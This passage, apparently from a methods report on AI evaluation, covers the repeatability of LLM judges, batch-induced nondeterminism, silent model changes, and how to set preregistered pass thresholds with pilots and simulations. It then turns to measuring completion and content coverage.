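| Valid replies | 1,496 of 1,496 pairs | 100 of 100 |
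| Requests identical to the plan | Enforced by the software | 100 of 100 hashes match |
| Model name in the reply | Constant | Constant |
| Stability required | Correlation of 0.90 | 99% identical |
| Stability found | 0.400 | 78% |

The abandoned first version had a similar record, with 1,814 of 1,816 calls delivered. A completion gate like the one in the invented campaign would have passed all three runs. Zhu and Zhang recommend reporting these checks separately from the scientific verdict, because delivering every call is no evidence that the judge would give the same answer again.

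### Solutions too close to rank

Individual scores in the first campaign were stable. When scoring was repeated, the typical score changed by 0.0067, well within the limit of 0.03 that Zhu and Zhang had also fixed in advance. But the scores of the four solutions to a problem typically spanned only 0.0114, and the closest two typically differed by about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, some 20 million times less than the typical change on repetition. In 12 of the 32 repeated groups, at least two scores were exactly equal. Solutions this close swap ranks more or less at random. The limit of 0.03 was far too loose to ensure a stable ranking, because a judge could meet it while its scores moved by more than twice the distance between the best and worst solutions.

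The task design caused these near-ties. About 78% of the solutions were correct, and for roughly 84% of the problems the four solutions were all right or all wrong, which left little to rank. The judge's rankings were more repeatable when it could tell the solutions apart. With half of each solution visible, the median correlation was 0.77. With a quarter visible it was zero, because the solutions had not yet diverged. It was also zero with the full solutions visible, because the judge could see the final answers and gave nearly the same score to equally correct solutions.

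Zhu and Zhang later tested whether the judge could separate solutions that really differed. They wrote sets of ten candidates in identical wording, one correct and nine with a known arithmetic slip, and asked the judge to rank them. It ranked the correct candidate above a wrong one in 76% to 99% of comparisons, depending on the size of the error. But in four of the five types of slip, the success rate did not rise with the size of the error, and for the largest errors of one type it was only 33%, worse than guessing. The rankings therefore did not reliably show how wrong a solution was.

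### Why identical requests get different replies

Near-ties explain why a small disturbance changes a ranking. When the requests are identical to the byte, the disturbance most likely comes from the way providers share their computers among customers. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, describes the mechanism. Computers round numbers after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. A server handles many users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. Customers cannot see how busy the server is, so the tiny differences look random to them. These differences usually have no effect, but when two possible next words are almost equally probable, they can change which one the model produces, and the rest of the reply then follows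 from that word.

Thinking Machines sent one request about the physicist Richard Feynman to an open model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different replies. The first 102 tokens (words or pieces of words) were identical in every reply. The replies first differed at the next token, where 992 began to give his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The company then replaced the arithmetic routines with versions that add in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 replies were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the fastest version with these routines took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26.

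### Matching the measure to the claim

In the same 100 replays, agreement was 78% on complete rankings, 95% on the top candidate and 98.6% on pairs. Ten candidates form 45 pairs, so the replays contained 4,500 pairs, of which 64 changed order. A single swapped pair is enough to change a complete ranking, so exact-match agreement falls much faster than pairwise agreement. Eleven of the 22 changed rankings differed only by a swap of two neighbours, and the other 11 accounted for the remaining 53 changed pairs. If the changes had been spread independently over all the pairs, only about 52% of the rankings would have stayed the same.

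Zhu and Zhang's rule is to choose, before the freeze, a measure as detailed as the claim it will support. If a study will use only the winning candidate, its gate should test whether the winner stays the same. If it will use preferences between pairs, the gate should test those, with a stated tolerance. A gate stricter than the claim requires stops studies that could have proceeded, and a looser one lets through claims that the instrument cannot support. The rule does not justify changing the measure after a failure. It also leaves open whether the second campaign's gate was too strict, which depends on whether the research needed the complete order.

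Results from model leaderboards support the rule. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had four judge models compare the answers of ten models, including two of the judges, with a fixed baseline, and repeated every judgement ten times at temperature 0. On a set of 500 prompts, two runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro disagreed on 4.9% of individual verdicts, but no model switched between beating the baseline and losing to it, and the membership of the top one, top three and top five was the same in all ten runs. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, wins and losses against the baseline were equally stable, but the membership of the top three changed between more than half of the pairs of runs. Sonnet's runs disagreed on 5.2% of individual verdicts, so the two judges would have had almost the same result on a gate that measured single verdicts. Only a gate on the membership of the top three would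 have shown that Sonnet's judgements could not support a claim about which models belonged there.

Ayyagari also found that, with Gemini as the judge, six of the nine adjacent pairs on the leaderboard were statistically indistinguishable, and averaging out the judge's noise left the count at six. The main cause was the limited number of prompts, so a gate on the judge's stability covers only part of the uncertainty in a ranking.

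The claim in the invented campaign is less fragile because it is about an average. Suppose a judge scores the 2,400 runs twice and changes 5% of its verdicts, independently and equally often in each direction. The measured advantage of condition A would then typically shift by about 0.9 percentage points. An advantage of 8 points would clear the 3-point threshold on both scorings, but one of 3.2 points could clear it on one and miss it on the other.

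### Why more sampling did not help

To reduce measurement noise, Zhu and Zhang originally planned to have the judge give many separate yes-or-no answers about each solution and to use the share of yes answers as the score. They simulated this plan 500 times at each of seven sample sizes, using the recorded scores as the true probabilities.

| Answers per measurement | Judge calls | Median rank correlation | Simulations that passed |
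|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 11,968 | 0.33 | 0 of 500 |
| 32 | 47,872 | 0.28 | 0 of 500 |
| 100 | 149,600 | 0.40 | 0 of 500 |
| 500 | 748,000 | 0.57 | 0 of 500 |

None of the 500 simulations passed, which by the zero-failure formula puts the chance of passing below 0.6% at 95% confidence. Averaging more answers reduces the noise but does not widen the gaps between solutions. For scores near one half, resolving a gap of 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ would take more than 10¹⁸ answers per solution, and no number of answers can separate an exact tie. This result applies only to this set of problems, and extra sampling might well have been enough if the solutions had clearly differed in quality.

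Repeating the ranking looks more promising for the second gate. Zhu and Zhang simulated a judge that ranks the same ten candidates several times, then combined each candidate's positions into a final ranking. Two combined rankings matched exactly 94% of the time with three calls each, 98% with five and 99.9% with nine. Nine calls per measurement could therefore have met the 99% threshold. The team would have to fix the number of calls and the way of combining them in advance, and keep every reply, because repeating a request until two rankings agree would guarantee a pass. The simulated figures are based on a single provider's noise, and nobody has yet tested them on live calls.

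### Different days, providers and servers

Zhu and Zhang at first called the next-day failure "overnight drift" because they assumed the provider had changed something between the two runs. They tested this by sending the 100 requests five times a day, at least two hours apart, on two days. Before starting, they decided that a difference of less than 3 percentage points between same-day and cross-day agreement would count as constant noise, and one of 10 points or more as a real change between days. Median agreement was 80.5% within a day and 80.0% between days, so they withdrew the name. A second round over five days gave 81.5% within a day and 81.0% between days. One of the five days was noticeably less stable, at 78%, and none of their checks that morning had given any warning.

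Changing provider did not solve the problem either. They sent the same requests to four providers, and separately to an open model on their own server, which used the kind of arithmetic routines that Thinking Machines recommends. They tested the server while it was otherwise idle and again with eight other streams of requests running.

| Judge | Identical rankings, malformed replies count as disagreement | Identical rankings, valid replies only |
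|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small | 74.0% | 74.0% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 77.5% | 77.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 87.0% | 87.9% |
| Own server, busy | 83.0% | 89.3% |
| Own server, idle | 92.8% | 98.7% |

Zhu and Zhang emphasise the right-hand column for their own server, but the criterion they had fixed in advance was the left-hand one. On that criterion the idle server still had the highest agreement, though its lead over DeepSeek was much smaller. Its agreement was below 99% in both columns. The experiment covers one model on one type of server. It shows that a heavy load is enough to produce instability of the size seen at commercial providers, but it cannot show that load is the cause there.

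Some providers return a "fingerprint" with each reply, a code meant to identify the system version that produced it. These codes were little help. Mistral and Qwen returned none. OpenAI returned 19 different codes in one day, and replies with the same code agreed no more often than replies with different codes. About 12% of DeepSeek's repeated rankings changed even though its code stayed the same.

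### Slow change behind a fixed name

Repeating a request within a day or a week cannot detect slower changes. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) sent byte-identical request files to the same date-stamped version of GPT-4.1 in September 2025 and September 2026. The model had to decide how much to invest in a startup, and the requests varied the founder's name and university. In 2025 the model offered more money to founders from elite universities. A year later this premium had shrunk by about a fifth, and the overall pattern of bias was significantly different. Each round had 5,400 calls, so random variation between single replies should largely have averaged out. Zhu and Zhang used the same version of GPT-4.1 and found no difference between one day and the next, which is compatible with a change over a year.

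In 2025 Facchini did not save the model name returned with each reply, so the earlier model can be identified only from the code that sent the requests. The study also cannot establish what changed at the provider. Other model changes were visible. Of the four models in the 2025 round, two had been retired by the following September and a third was no longer available through the same service. In October 2026 Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to its successor, Gemini 3.8 Flash.

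Naming a model in a frozen plan therefore does not prevent the model from changing. Zhu and Zhang advise saving the model name returned with every reply, which would reveal a substitution only if the returned name changed. Facchini argues that providers should have to announce changes, and that each change should trigger a new audit. In a campaign that lasts months, passing a stability gate in the first week is weak evidence of stability in the last week.

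### How other judges compare

Many judges are more stable than the one in this audit, at least on simpler questions. There are far fewer ways for noise to change the result when a judge picks the better of two answers than when it ranks ten.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, measured how often 16 judges agreed with themselves at temperature 0. The average was 94% on one widely used set of comparisons and 91% on a harder one. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), setting the temperature to 0 reduced the rate of changed verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1 mini. The most stable results come from *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), which tested five models built specifically to make decisions. Four repeated every choice on 50 items and the fifth repeated 96%, though each item was repeated only once.

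Judges differ widely even on the same servers. Ayyagari found that Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts on the 500-prompt set, about one fortieth of the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A threshold that suits one judge may be trivial or impossible for another to meet, so a team cannot safely copy a threshold from a published study.

A judge can also pass a stability gate and still be a poor instrument. Among the judges that Norman and colleagues tested, Qwen 3 8B was the most consistent, with 99% self-agreement. It was also the most biased by the order of the two answers, and its verdicts on the harder set were among the least accurate.

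### How far one case reaches

The audit's strongest conclusion is that a campaign can have flawless delivery records and still depend on an instrument whose results are not repeatable. One example is enough to show this, and it was true of two runs here. The audit also shows that careful preregistration does not protect a team from choosing an impossible threshold. Zhu and Zhang had specified the measure, the denominator and the treatment of invalid data in unusual detail, but they had never measured the quantities to which the thresholds applied.

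The explanation for the failures is less general, because the evidence on near-ties comes from one judge, one family of arithmetic problems and one prompt template. As Zhu and Zhang say, the task design produced the near-ties, so a campaign that compares clearly different answers may never have this problem. The four-provider test widens the evidence on repeatability, but it used the same 100 requests for a ranking of ten, a format especially sensitive to small changes.

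Zhu and Zhang disclose several deviations. In the second campaign, they froze the plan for the calibration stage after seeing two development results, so they do not describe that campaign as fully preregistered. They did freeze the replay test and its 99% threshold before the replay began. Seeing results early would be more likely to help a team pass a gate than fail it, so this deviation gives little reason to doubt the failure. They also discarded several faulty runs but kept the records. One attempt at the same-day test produced 100 replies with no usable rankings because a setting had never reached the server. They threw out another day's data because two copies of the program had written to the same folder. They can no longer reconstruct the exact configuration for 19 early runs, so they treat conclusions from those runs as exploratory.

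One case cannot show how often teams freeze thresholds that their instruments cannot meet, which would take a sample of campaigns, including unpublished ones. The audit also does not test the remedy. Zhu and Zhang estimate that a pilot with about 2% of the study's calls would have shown that both thresholds were unreachable, but they made this estimate afterwards and have not reported a campaign that used a pilot to set its gates.

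## Setting and locking thresholds with pilots and simulations

The two gates in the judge audit failed on quantities that nobody had measured before the thresholds became binding. To prevent this, Zhu and Zhang propose that a team pilot its instrument, simulate the gate, and freeze the threshold only if the simulated gate distinguishes a sound instrument from a poor one.

### Pilot, simulate, freeze

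The pilot is a small run whose data stay out of the main results. It should measure how much a result changes on repetition (the instrument's noise) and the size of the differences the campaign will have to detect. It can be very cheap. The pilot that finally showed the 99% threshold could not be met cost 3 yuan, less than half a US dollar.

The team simulates a healthy version of the instrument, which behaves as it did in the pilot, and a degraded version that the team would not want to rely on. It generates many sets of artificial results from each version and applies the gate to every set. Under Zhu and Zhang's rule, the healthy version should pass at least 90% of the time and the degraded version at most 10%. If the gate misses either limit, the team changes the threshold, the number of runs or the measure, and simulates again. Once both limits hold, the team freezes the gate.

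These limits are lenient for a campaign with several gates. With three independent gates, a healthy campaign that passes each one 90% of the time will pass all three only 73% of the time.

### A completion gate for the invented campaign

The completion gate in the invented campaign requires 108 of the 120 cells to be valid, but the plan doesn't specify how many of a cell's 20 runs must succeed for the cell to count. Planners can use a pilot and a simulation to set that minimum.

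The organisers run each of the 120 model-scenario pairs twice, for 240 pilot runs. Suppose 12 of them (5%) time out or return unusable output. The organisers then use a 5% loss rate for the healthy version of the campaign. For the degraded version, they use 12%, a rate they judge too high for a fair comparison. They then calculate how often each version would reach 108 valid cells under four possible definitions of a valid cell. If runs fail independently, they can calculate this directly from the binomial distribution.

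| Valid runs needed per cell, out of 20 | Healthy campaign passes (5% lost) | Degraded campaign passes (12% lost) |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | under 1% | under 1% |
| 18 | 88% | under 1% |
| 17 | over 99% | under 1% |
| 16 | over 99% | 81% |

Only the third definition, which requires 17 valid runs, meets both limits, so the organisers freeze it. Requiring 18 would stop about one healthy campaign in eight, and requiring 16 would let most degraded campaigns through.

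The pilot estimate is itself noisy. Twelve failures in 240 runs are compatible with a true loss rate from about 3% to 9%. If the true rate were 8.5%, the frozen gate would pass only 79% of the time. Organisers who would accept losing 8.5% of runs need a larger pilot or a looser rule.

### Taking a tolerance from the noise

Zhu and Zhang suggest deriving the threshold for stability gates from the pilot's measurements. A team could repeat the pilot many times, record how much the results disagree, and set the tolerance at the 95th percentile of that disagreement. The main campaign then passes the gate only if the whole confidence interval for its disagreement lies within the tolerance. A small sample has a wide interval, so a team cannot pass by collecting too little data.

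A gate on rankings also needs a pilot estimate of the smallest difference the instrument can detect. Zhu and Zhang would exclude pairs closer than this from the denominator, under a rule written before anyone sees the data, and report how many they excluded. They would also require a minimum share of problems to have both right and wrong solutions. They now say they should have rejected their own first problem set at the design stage because it fails this test.

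### A simulated release gate

*AGO AI Quality Gate* (Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that an Italian consulting firm uses for assistants that answer questions from a client's documents. The gate compares a new version's pass rate on a set of test cases with the old version's and calculates the probability that the new version is worse by more than 3 percentage points. It blocks the release if that probability is 80% or higher, sends the decision to a human reviewer if it is at least 40% but below 80%, and promotes the new version if it is below 40%.

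The team simulated the gate on test sets of 20 to 200 cases, with 1,000 repetitions for each size. The cases fell into three groups, in which the old version passed 90%, 85% and 80% of the time. The new version's pass rate was 5 points lower, the same, or 5 points higher across all groups. The team compared the gate with a naive rule that promoted any version whose observed pass rate was no more than 3 points below the old one's. The table gives the share of new versions promoted.

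| Cases | Worse, naive rule | Worse, AGO gate | Unchanged, AGO gate | Better, AGO gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 41.8% | 33.0% | 51.4% | 71.5% |
| 30 | 37.4% | 35.1% | 52.7% | 78.9% |
| 50 | 38.1% | 34.5% | 60.7% | 85.1% |
| 100 | 38.4% | 29.9% | 70.0% | 95.9% |
| 200 | 29.3% | 22.2% | 76.2% | 99.4% |

The AGO gate promoted fewer worsened versions than the naive rule at every size, but it still promoted between 22% and 35% of them. It also held back up to half of the unchanged versions. The gate does not meet Zhu and Zhang's standard for being frozen at these test set sizes. A normal approximation, which comes within three points of the simulated results at 200 cases, suggests that the gate would need about 700 cases per version to promote at most 10% of the worsened versions and at least 90% of the unchanged ones. Zeloni and colleagues say their clients' test sets usually hold tens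 to a few hundred cases. With so little data, no threshold can make both errors rare, and the gate is useful in practice for sending doubtful decisions to a person.

The simulation was more useful for choosing between thresholds. A second setting of the gate sent cases to review only at 50%. On the same artificial data, it promoted 29.8% to 43.9% of the worsened versions, no better than the naive rule. Most of the protection therefore comes from the review threshold, and the more elaborate statistics add little on their own.

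### Simulating a whole study before it starts

A team can simulate a single gate or its entire analysis. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) studied how language models combine reports when some come from the same source, and whether an instruction to count each source once improves the answer. Its conclusions depended on 95% confidence intervals, which contain the true value 95% of the time only if the statistical method suits the data.

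Before sending any formal request, they tested the method on artificial studies. In each one, a program drew a new set of problems, generated answers from four simulated models with known behaviour, and ran the full planned analysis. The true value was known, so the program could record whether the interval contained it. The final round ran 20,000 such studies in each of 45 scenarios, or 900,000 in all. Three scenarios explored extreme cases. The other 42 were gating scenarios, in which the intervals had to contain the true value at least 94% of the time and the false positive rate could not exceed 6%, both after allowing for simulation error.

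Shao and colleagues also checked whether a method with exactly the right error rates would pass the gate. With 10,000 studies per scenario, simulation noise alone could have made it fail. They doubled the studies to 20,000 per scenario and kept the same thresholds, which raised such a method's chance of passing all 161 checks to at least 99.85%.

The method met the criteria in 39 of the 42 gating scenarios. In the other three, the simulated models almost always followed one rule but switched to another in 0.5% to 1% of cases. The planned analysis estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed answers, so when switches are this rare, the estimate depends heavily on how many appear in the sample. In the worst scenario, the 95% intervals contained the true value only 86.4% of the time.

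The team then reclassified the three scenarios as outside the method's scope. It also added a screen that would downgrade the study's conclusions to descriptive ones if the real models' answers were nearly constant. The method had failed under the original list of gating scenarios, but the change was still legitimate because the team made it before registering the study or collecting formal data, and because it narrowed what the study could claim.

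### Green, amber and red zones in medical pilot trials

Medicine has used gates of this kind the longest. Before a large clinical trial, researchers often run a pilot to find out whether they can recruit enough patients, keep them in the trial and deliver the treatment as intended. The pilot can be a separate study, called an external pilot, or the first stage of the main trial, called an internal pilot, whose patients count towards the final result. Both kinds usually have progression criteria, which determine whether the main trial goes ahead.

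Many trials use three zones instead of a single threshold. Green means proceed, red means stop, and amber means proceed only after fixing the problem. *Determining Sample Size for Progression Criteria for Pragmatic Pilot RCTs* (Lewis, Bromley and colleagues, 2021) shows how to choose a sample size for such a rule. The pilot should be large enough that, if the true value is at the green boundary, the result will usually be significantly better than the red boundary.

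In their example, the measure is the share of patients who receive the treatment as intended. Red is 50% or less and green is 75% or more. They want a 5% chance of a false alarm at the red boundary and 90% power at the green one. The sample-size formula used earlier for failure rates gives

n = [1.282 × √(0.75 × 0.25) + 1.645 × √(0.5 × 0.5)]² / (0.75 − 0.5)² = 30.4

and a correction for small samples raises this to about 34 patients. With 34 patients, a result of 23 or more is significantly above 50%. The exact binomial probabilities show how the zones would perform.

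| Patients treated as intended, out of 34 | Zone | Chance if the true rate is 50% | Chance if the true rate is 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–17 | Red | 57% | under 1% |
| 18–22 | Amber, not clearly better than red | 40% | 12% |
| 23–25 | Amber, clearly better than red | 3% | 37% |
| 26–34 | Green | under 1% | 51% |

A trial on the green boundary is almost never stopped outright, but it reaches the green zone only about half the time. Most of the uncertain results fall in the amber zone, where the significance test separates those that need major changes from those that probably need only minor ones. An AI campaign could use the same design, and human review in the AGO gate is in effect an amber zone.

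Herbert, Julious and Goodacre (2019), in *Progression Criteria in Trials with an Internal Pilot*, audited 134 trials that a British public funder had approved between 2012 and 2016, 97 of which planned an internal pilot. Use of the three-zone format rose from 2 of 17 trials in 2015 to 16 of 26 in 2016. A typical trial aimed to recruit a fifth of its patients in the first third of the recruitment period. Recruitment often starts slowly, but a low target is also easier to meet, and the paper recommends that investigators justify their targets.

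The audit covered only plans, so it cannot show how often teams followed their criteria. In *Progression from External Pilot to Definitive Randomised Controlled Trial* (Mellor, Eddy and colleagues, 2021), 17 of 37 completed external pilots strictly met all their criteria, but 30 of the 37 teams said they intended to proceed. At least 13 teams therefore planned to go ahead after missing a criterion. Some may have had good reasons, such as a narrow miss with an obvious remedy. Even so, a rule that teams override this often gives much less protection than its stated error rates suggest.

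### Whether early thresholds are arbitrary

A fair objection to pre-specification is that a threshold chosen before the data exist is often a guess. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026) used two language models to grade answers and sent disputed cases to a human if the graders disagreed on more than 25% of the answers. Zhang's reason is that 25% is high enough to allow for random disagreement and low enough to catch systematic disagreement. That is plausible, but the same argument would support 15% or 35%.

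A pilot can replace part of the guess with a measurement. If two graders disagree on 20% of pilot answers even when both are working properly, a 15% disagreement threshold would trigger an audit nearly every time. But the pilot has to be large enough. Zeloni and colleagues could not tell from 300 cases whether a cheap grading model was better than guessing. With 1,200 cases, they found that it was slightly better.

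Organisers have to decide how much error is acceptable, because a pilot cannot show this. In the invented campaign, they measured the 5% loss rate but chose the 12% limit themselves. Shao and colleagues similarly made a judgement about which differences matter when they planned to estimate one effect to within 0.0046, a quarter of the largest effect they expected. Their simulations showed that this precision would take 744 problems at each of four levels.

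Fitting the threshold too closely to the pilot is also risky. A threshold based on a noisy instrument's usual performance will be lenient enough for that instrument to pass. Organisers avoid this by first working out how much noise they can accept and still support the claim, then using the pilot to check whether the instrument meets that limit. If it doesn't, they need a better instrument or a weaker claim. Medical teams often don't explain such choices. Of 160 pilot trial publications that Mellor and colleagues reviewed, 44 included a rationale for their progression criteria and 12 identified who had set them.

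### Locking the plan

Public registries such as the Open Science Framework and AsPredicted store a plan with a timestamp that its authors cannot alter. Shao and colleagues registered their study on the Open Science Framework on 28 October 2026 and began formal requests later the same day. The registration is still under embargo, so readers must rely on the paper's account of its contents. The paper lists eight departures from the registered rules and six corrections to the code.

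Other methods make it harder to change a plan unnoticed. In a physics study, Zhang computes a hash of the plan and writes it at the top of the file. Whenever someone saves a change to the project, an automatic check recomputes the hash and rejects the change if the two hashes differ. To correct a mistake, Zhang creates a new version with its own hash and keeps the old one. This protects against unnoticed edits by the team, but the owner of a private project can still rewrite its history. Depositing the hash with a registry or another outside party protects against that too.

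In the study of comments on software changes, Farrag built the lock into the analysis itself. Farrag first ran the whole analysis on a pilot of 60 software projects. It had to pass checks including complete data, agreement between two separate implementations of every statistical model, and a review by AI models from several developers. The final check recorded the hashes of the measuring code, the statistical code and the settings. If any of these files later changes, the remaining stages will not run. The lock prevents changes to the planned analysis after the results come in, but it allows additional analyses, several of which Farrag labels as later additions. Because the plan was never publicly registered, readers must also rely on Farrag's account of when it was frozen.

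A lock of this kind should block a run whenever its checks are inconclusive. Zhu and Zhang now recommend this default, after two of their discarded runs went wrong because a safety check let them continue after receiving input it could not recognise.

### Registering for a model that does not exist yet

None of these locks shows what a team tried beforehand. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* addresses this problem by testing on a later model. Researchers develop their method on current models, register it with a description of which future models are eligible, and run it on the first eligible model released.

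The description has to be precise enough for a stranger to decide whether a new release qualifies. It can name model families and set price limits or minimum benchmark scores. The plan also needs a rule for when to abandon a model and move to the next. In this study, a model was unusable if more than half of its answers were invalid. The rule was needed because Gemini 3 Pro Preview failed it under every configuration tested.

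The team tested the idea on two tasks with no real effect to find. One asked models to identify AI-written reviews among 100 scientific reviews from 2020, before AI writing tools were widely available. The other asked which of two days' food logs had fewer calories, and the second day was correct about half the time. The team tried 11 configurations of prompts and settings on 20 models. They counted a false effect when a model labeled at least 3% of the reviews AI-written or chose the second day at least 53% of the time. When a configuration produced a false effect on one model, it failed to do so on the next model in 17 of 23 cases on the first task and 32 of 44 on the second. In the preregistered test, which used a model released six days after registration, it failed to do so in 6 of 7 cases.

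These figures overstate how much the change of model contributes. On the food task, a model guessing at random has about a 31% chance of choosing the second day at least 53 times in 100. A chance effect would therefore disappear in 69% of repeats on the same model, close to the 73% observed with a new one. The protocol still protects against false results, but on this task the benefit may come mainly from repeating the test.

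For the models in the study, a researcher who registered on a random day would have waited only 14.5 days on average for the next eligible release. The team also planted effects of known size in the food data, and a run on the next model detected them about as often as a repeat run on the same model.

The protocol conflicts with the advice to pilot first, since nobody can measure the noise of an unreleased model. A threshold that suits today's models may be too strict or too lenient for the next one. Campaigns with an AI judge can partly avoid the conflict by piloting the judge, then keeping it fixed and using new models only as the models being tested.

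### What official guidance asks evaluators to fix

*Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, describes preregistration as best practice for AI evaluation. In preregistration, evaluators document, review and approve their experiments, along with draft reports of the results, before they start work with the model. They should define what they are measuring and why, state what is out of scope and, where possible, calculate how many test items they need.

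The guidance is most specific about keeping the data for developing a test separate from the data for the final result. It suggests using 2 to 5 items for first experiments, 70% to 80% for tuning prompts and settings, and the remaining 20% to 30% for the final evaluation. It says evaluators should not look at the final items until the tuning is finished. The network calls these percentages a rule of thumb, and they suit long lists of questions better than a campaign with few scenarios. In the invented campaign, they would leave only two to four of the 12 scenarios for the final result, so the organisers would do better to write separate practice prompts for each scenario.

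The network also recommends small trial runs, mainly to catch bugs and limit costs. It does not ask evaluators to set a pass threshold or calculate a gate's error rates from those runs.

### When the simulated failures are the wrong ones

A simulation tests a gate only against the failures its designers anticipated. If even a working instrument fails the simulated gate, the team has good reason to abandon the design, but a pass is weaker evidence in the design's favor. Zhu and Zhang use their simulations to plan study size and do not treat them as proof that a new design will work.

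For example, the calculation for the invented campaign's completion gate assumed that runs fail independently, so it did not test the case noted earlier, where a campaign loses one whole model and still passes. If an outage removes one model and the other nine lose 5% of their runs as expected, the campaign passes the gate 18% of the time. To catch this, the organisers also need a minimum completion rate for each model.

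The AGO simulation has a similar limitation. Its worsened versions dropped by 5 points in all three groups of cases. Critical cases made up a fifth of the test set, so a version that dropped by 25 points on those cases and stayed the same elsewhere would have the same average drop. The statistical comparison would give almost the same result for both, although most clients would consider the second version far more dangerous.

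A gate can also check the wrong property of an instrument. Farrag's program for detecting when reviewers mention code elsewhere in a project passed its pilot gate, and about 80% of the mentions it flagged were genuine. But in a validation sample of 600 comments, it found only 44% of the genuine mentions. Its results also did not support the expectation that project insiders would make such comments more often than outsiders.

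Pilots reveal failures that a team would not have imagined. Shao and colleagues based 14 of their gating scenarios on behaviour they had seen in a pilot, including the rare switches between rules. But in the real study, three models gave varied answers and one was almost perfectly constant, a combination that none of the registered scenarios covered. The team built a new scenario to match, and the intervals contained the true values about 95% of the time. However, they built it after seeing the results, and it represented the two most accurate models as making only small, smooth errors. The real models occasionally made large errors, which the team had to assess separately. They tried four assumptions about these large errors. One of the two main conclusions held up under three of the assumptions, and the other under only one.

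## Measuring and reporting coverage

A campaign's coverage can be incomplete because planned runs fail or because the plan leaves out situations that matter. Completion coverage measures the first problem as the share of planned cells or runs that produced valid, scored data. Content coverage measures the second as the share of a declared space of situations or behaviours that the scenarios reach. A campaign that finishes every run on 12 versions of the same request has complete data but tested only one situation.

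### What counts as a completed run

Organisers can calculate completion coverage over runs, cells, scenarios or models. Even for runs, the figure depends on how they treat unusable replies. Suppose an error at the provider leaves 60 of the invented campaign's 2,400 runs without a reply. Of the 2,340 replies, 40 stop mid-sentence, 30 are complete but the scoring program fails to score them, and 120 are refusals.

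| What counts as covered | Runs | Share of 2,400 |
|---|---|---|
| Any reply | 2,340 | 97.5% |
| A complete reply | 2,300 | 95.8% |
| A complete reply with a score | 2,270 | 94.6% |
| A complete reply with a score, refusals excluded | 2,150 | 89.6% |

A gate that required 90% of runs would pass under the first three definitions and fail under the last, so the plan needs a rule for each case. Provider errors are missing data, but a refusal is usually a result, since the safety instructions may be meant to produce it. Organisers can often recover an unscored reply by scoring the stored text again. Truncated replies cause the most trouble, because a scoring program can grade the fragment as a finished answer.

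The right rule for scoring a declined answer can differ within one study. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026) asked language models 3,000 questions that they mostly should not be able to answer, such as questions about invented people. Declining to answer counted as good behaviour. In a control test of 259 questions, a supplied document contained the answer, so declining counted as an error.

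Campaigns also need a rule for interrupted runs. *What Does an Evaluation License?* (2026) examines whether outsiders can recompute claims based on Inspect Evals, a public library of AI tests. In one comparison, a model's run over 78 tasks stopped early. The paper recommends reporting results in a table by task and marking the unfinished ones, because scoring them as zero would record failures that were never observed, and dropping the model would change which models the comparison covers.

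### Where the missing cells fall

If 9 of the invented campaign's 120 cells are missing, coverage is 92.5% and the completion gate passes. It passes whether the missing cells are spread across nine scenarios, leaving each with results from nine models, or are all in one scenario, leaving it with results from only one model.

This can produce a false pass. Suppose that, on each of ten models, condition A beats condition B by 4 points in eleven scenarios and loses by 10 points in the twelfth. The true average advantage is 2.8 points, below the 3 points the organisers want to claim. If nine of the twelfth scenario's ten cells are missing, the average over the remaining 111 cells is 3.9 points. Averaging within each scenario first would give 2.8 points again, but a twelfth of the result would then depend on one model.

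A threshold on the total can prevent this only if it is very strict. The present gate allows 12 missing cells, more than the ten in a whole scenario. To guarantee at least eight models in every scenario, or at least ten of the 12 scenarios for every model, the gate would have to require 118 cells (98.3%), allowing only two to be missing.

The organisers would do better to keep the total at 108 and add those two minimums as separate requirements. They still need the total because a campaign could meet both minimums with only 100 valid cells. If runs fail independently at the pilot's 5% rate and a cell needs 17 valid runs, the two minimums would stop a healthy campaign only about 1% of the time.

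Floors also protect comparisons between models by raising the minimum number of scenarios they have in common. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) calls data "unpaired" when models have few test items in common, and measures this by the share of one model's items that another model also answered. Two models that each complete nine of 12 scenarios may have only six in common. With a floor of ten, they share at least eight. The plan also needs to state what happens when a floor is missed, since at least one research campaign missed its own completeness rule and still analysed its data.

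### How a panel of models shrinks

Şenol and colleagues registered 21 routes, each a model accessed through a particular provider. Six routes failed checks that the team had set in advance, and the team did not replace them. The other 15 completed the test, and 14 of those entered the confirmatory analysis. The analysis therefore covered 93% of the routes that completed the test and 67% of those registered.

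| Unit | Planned | Obtained | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routes that completed the test | 21 | 15 | 71% |
| Routes in the confirmatory analysis | 21 | 14 | 67% |
| Fully scored records, 14 analysed routes | 42,000 | 41,995 | 99.99% |
| Fully scored records in the confirmatory analysis, out of those planned for all 21 routes | 63,000 | 41,995 | 67% |
| Pairs of an older and a newer model | 8 | 4 | 50% |

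Losing four of the eight pairs weakened the results most. All four remaining newer models scored higher than their predecessors, but the planned test cannot give a p-value below 0.125 with four pairs, whereas it could have reached 0.008 with eight. The losses were also not random. One pair was lost because its older model was no longer available, two because the newer model's reasoning could not be switched off as the protocol required, and one because the newer model did not return replies reliably. The results therefore describe models that were available and could answer without extended reasoning.

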